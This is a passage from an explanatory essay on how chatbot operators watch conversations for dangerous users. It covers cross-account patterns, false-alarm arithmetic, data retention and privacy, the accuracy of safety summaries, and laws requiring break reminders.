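Some warning signs become clear only across several conversations. A user might describe a grievance against a colleague on Monday and ask about the colleague's daily routine in a new chat on Thursday. Either conversation could be harmless by itself, and a monitor that reviews each chat separately can't connect them.

Other patterns involve several accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts that probably originated in China and wrote social-media posts for a covert campaign against American data centres. The accounts gave their instructions in Simplified Chinese and repeatedly asked for content in both English and Chinese. This pattern is not visible in a single post against a data centre, which looks like an ordinary political opinion. OpenAI banned the whole cluster.

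Linking conversations from the same account can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to dangerous people. Two warning signs each appear in half of the dangerous accounts and 1% of the harmless ones, in separate conversations and independently of each other. An alarm that looks for just one of these signs flags 50 dangerous accounts and about 100,000 harmless ones. If the alarm requires both signs, it flags 25 dangerous accounts and about 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers have far less to read, but the alarm misses three-quarters of the dangerous accounts, and almost all the accounts it flags are still harmless.

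To connect two conversations, the operator has to keep the first, or notes about it, until the second takes place. It can't know in advance whose remarks will matter, so it has to keep material about many people who will never do anything dangerous. If it deletes everything after a month, it will miss a pattern that takes two months to develop.

Much of this material is intimate. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of American adults reported using chatbots for mental health. Al-Sibai reported that many people were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scans conversations and may refer threats against others to the police. At that time OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. Users who expect a stranger to read their messages may also stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, leaving the monitor less to detect.

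Safety summaries reduce how much data an operator has to keep, but they can be wrong. In OpenAI's own evaluations, they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. A mistaken summary about self-harm could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious in a later conversation. If the original conversation is gone, a reviewer can't check the summary against it.

Companies can also limit which conversations human reviewers read. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse*, for example, the company's reviewers check conversations for child sexual exploitation only when a classifier flags possible abuse. This protects most users' privacy, but it doesn't show how many harmful conversations the classifier missed. To find out, an operator could ask users to donate unflagged conversations for people to label.

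### Laws about long chats

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to remind the user at least every three hours of continuing interaction that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The law also requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. Draft rules published by China's internet regulator in December 2025 would require human-like chatbot services to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use.

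Timed reminders don't require a classifier or anyone to read the conversation. But California's reminder would not have applied to Brooks, who was 47. If it had, he could have received up to 100 reminders in his 300 hours with ChatGPT, and the later ones would probably not have persuaded him if the earlier ones had not. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot for 20 minutes every evening for a year would receive no reminders under either rule.
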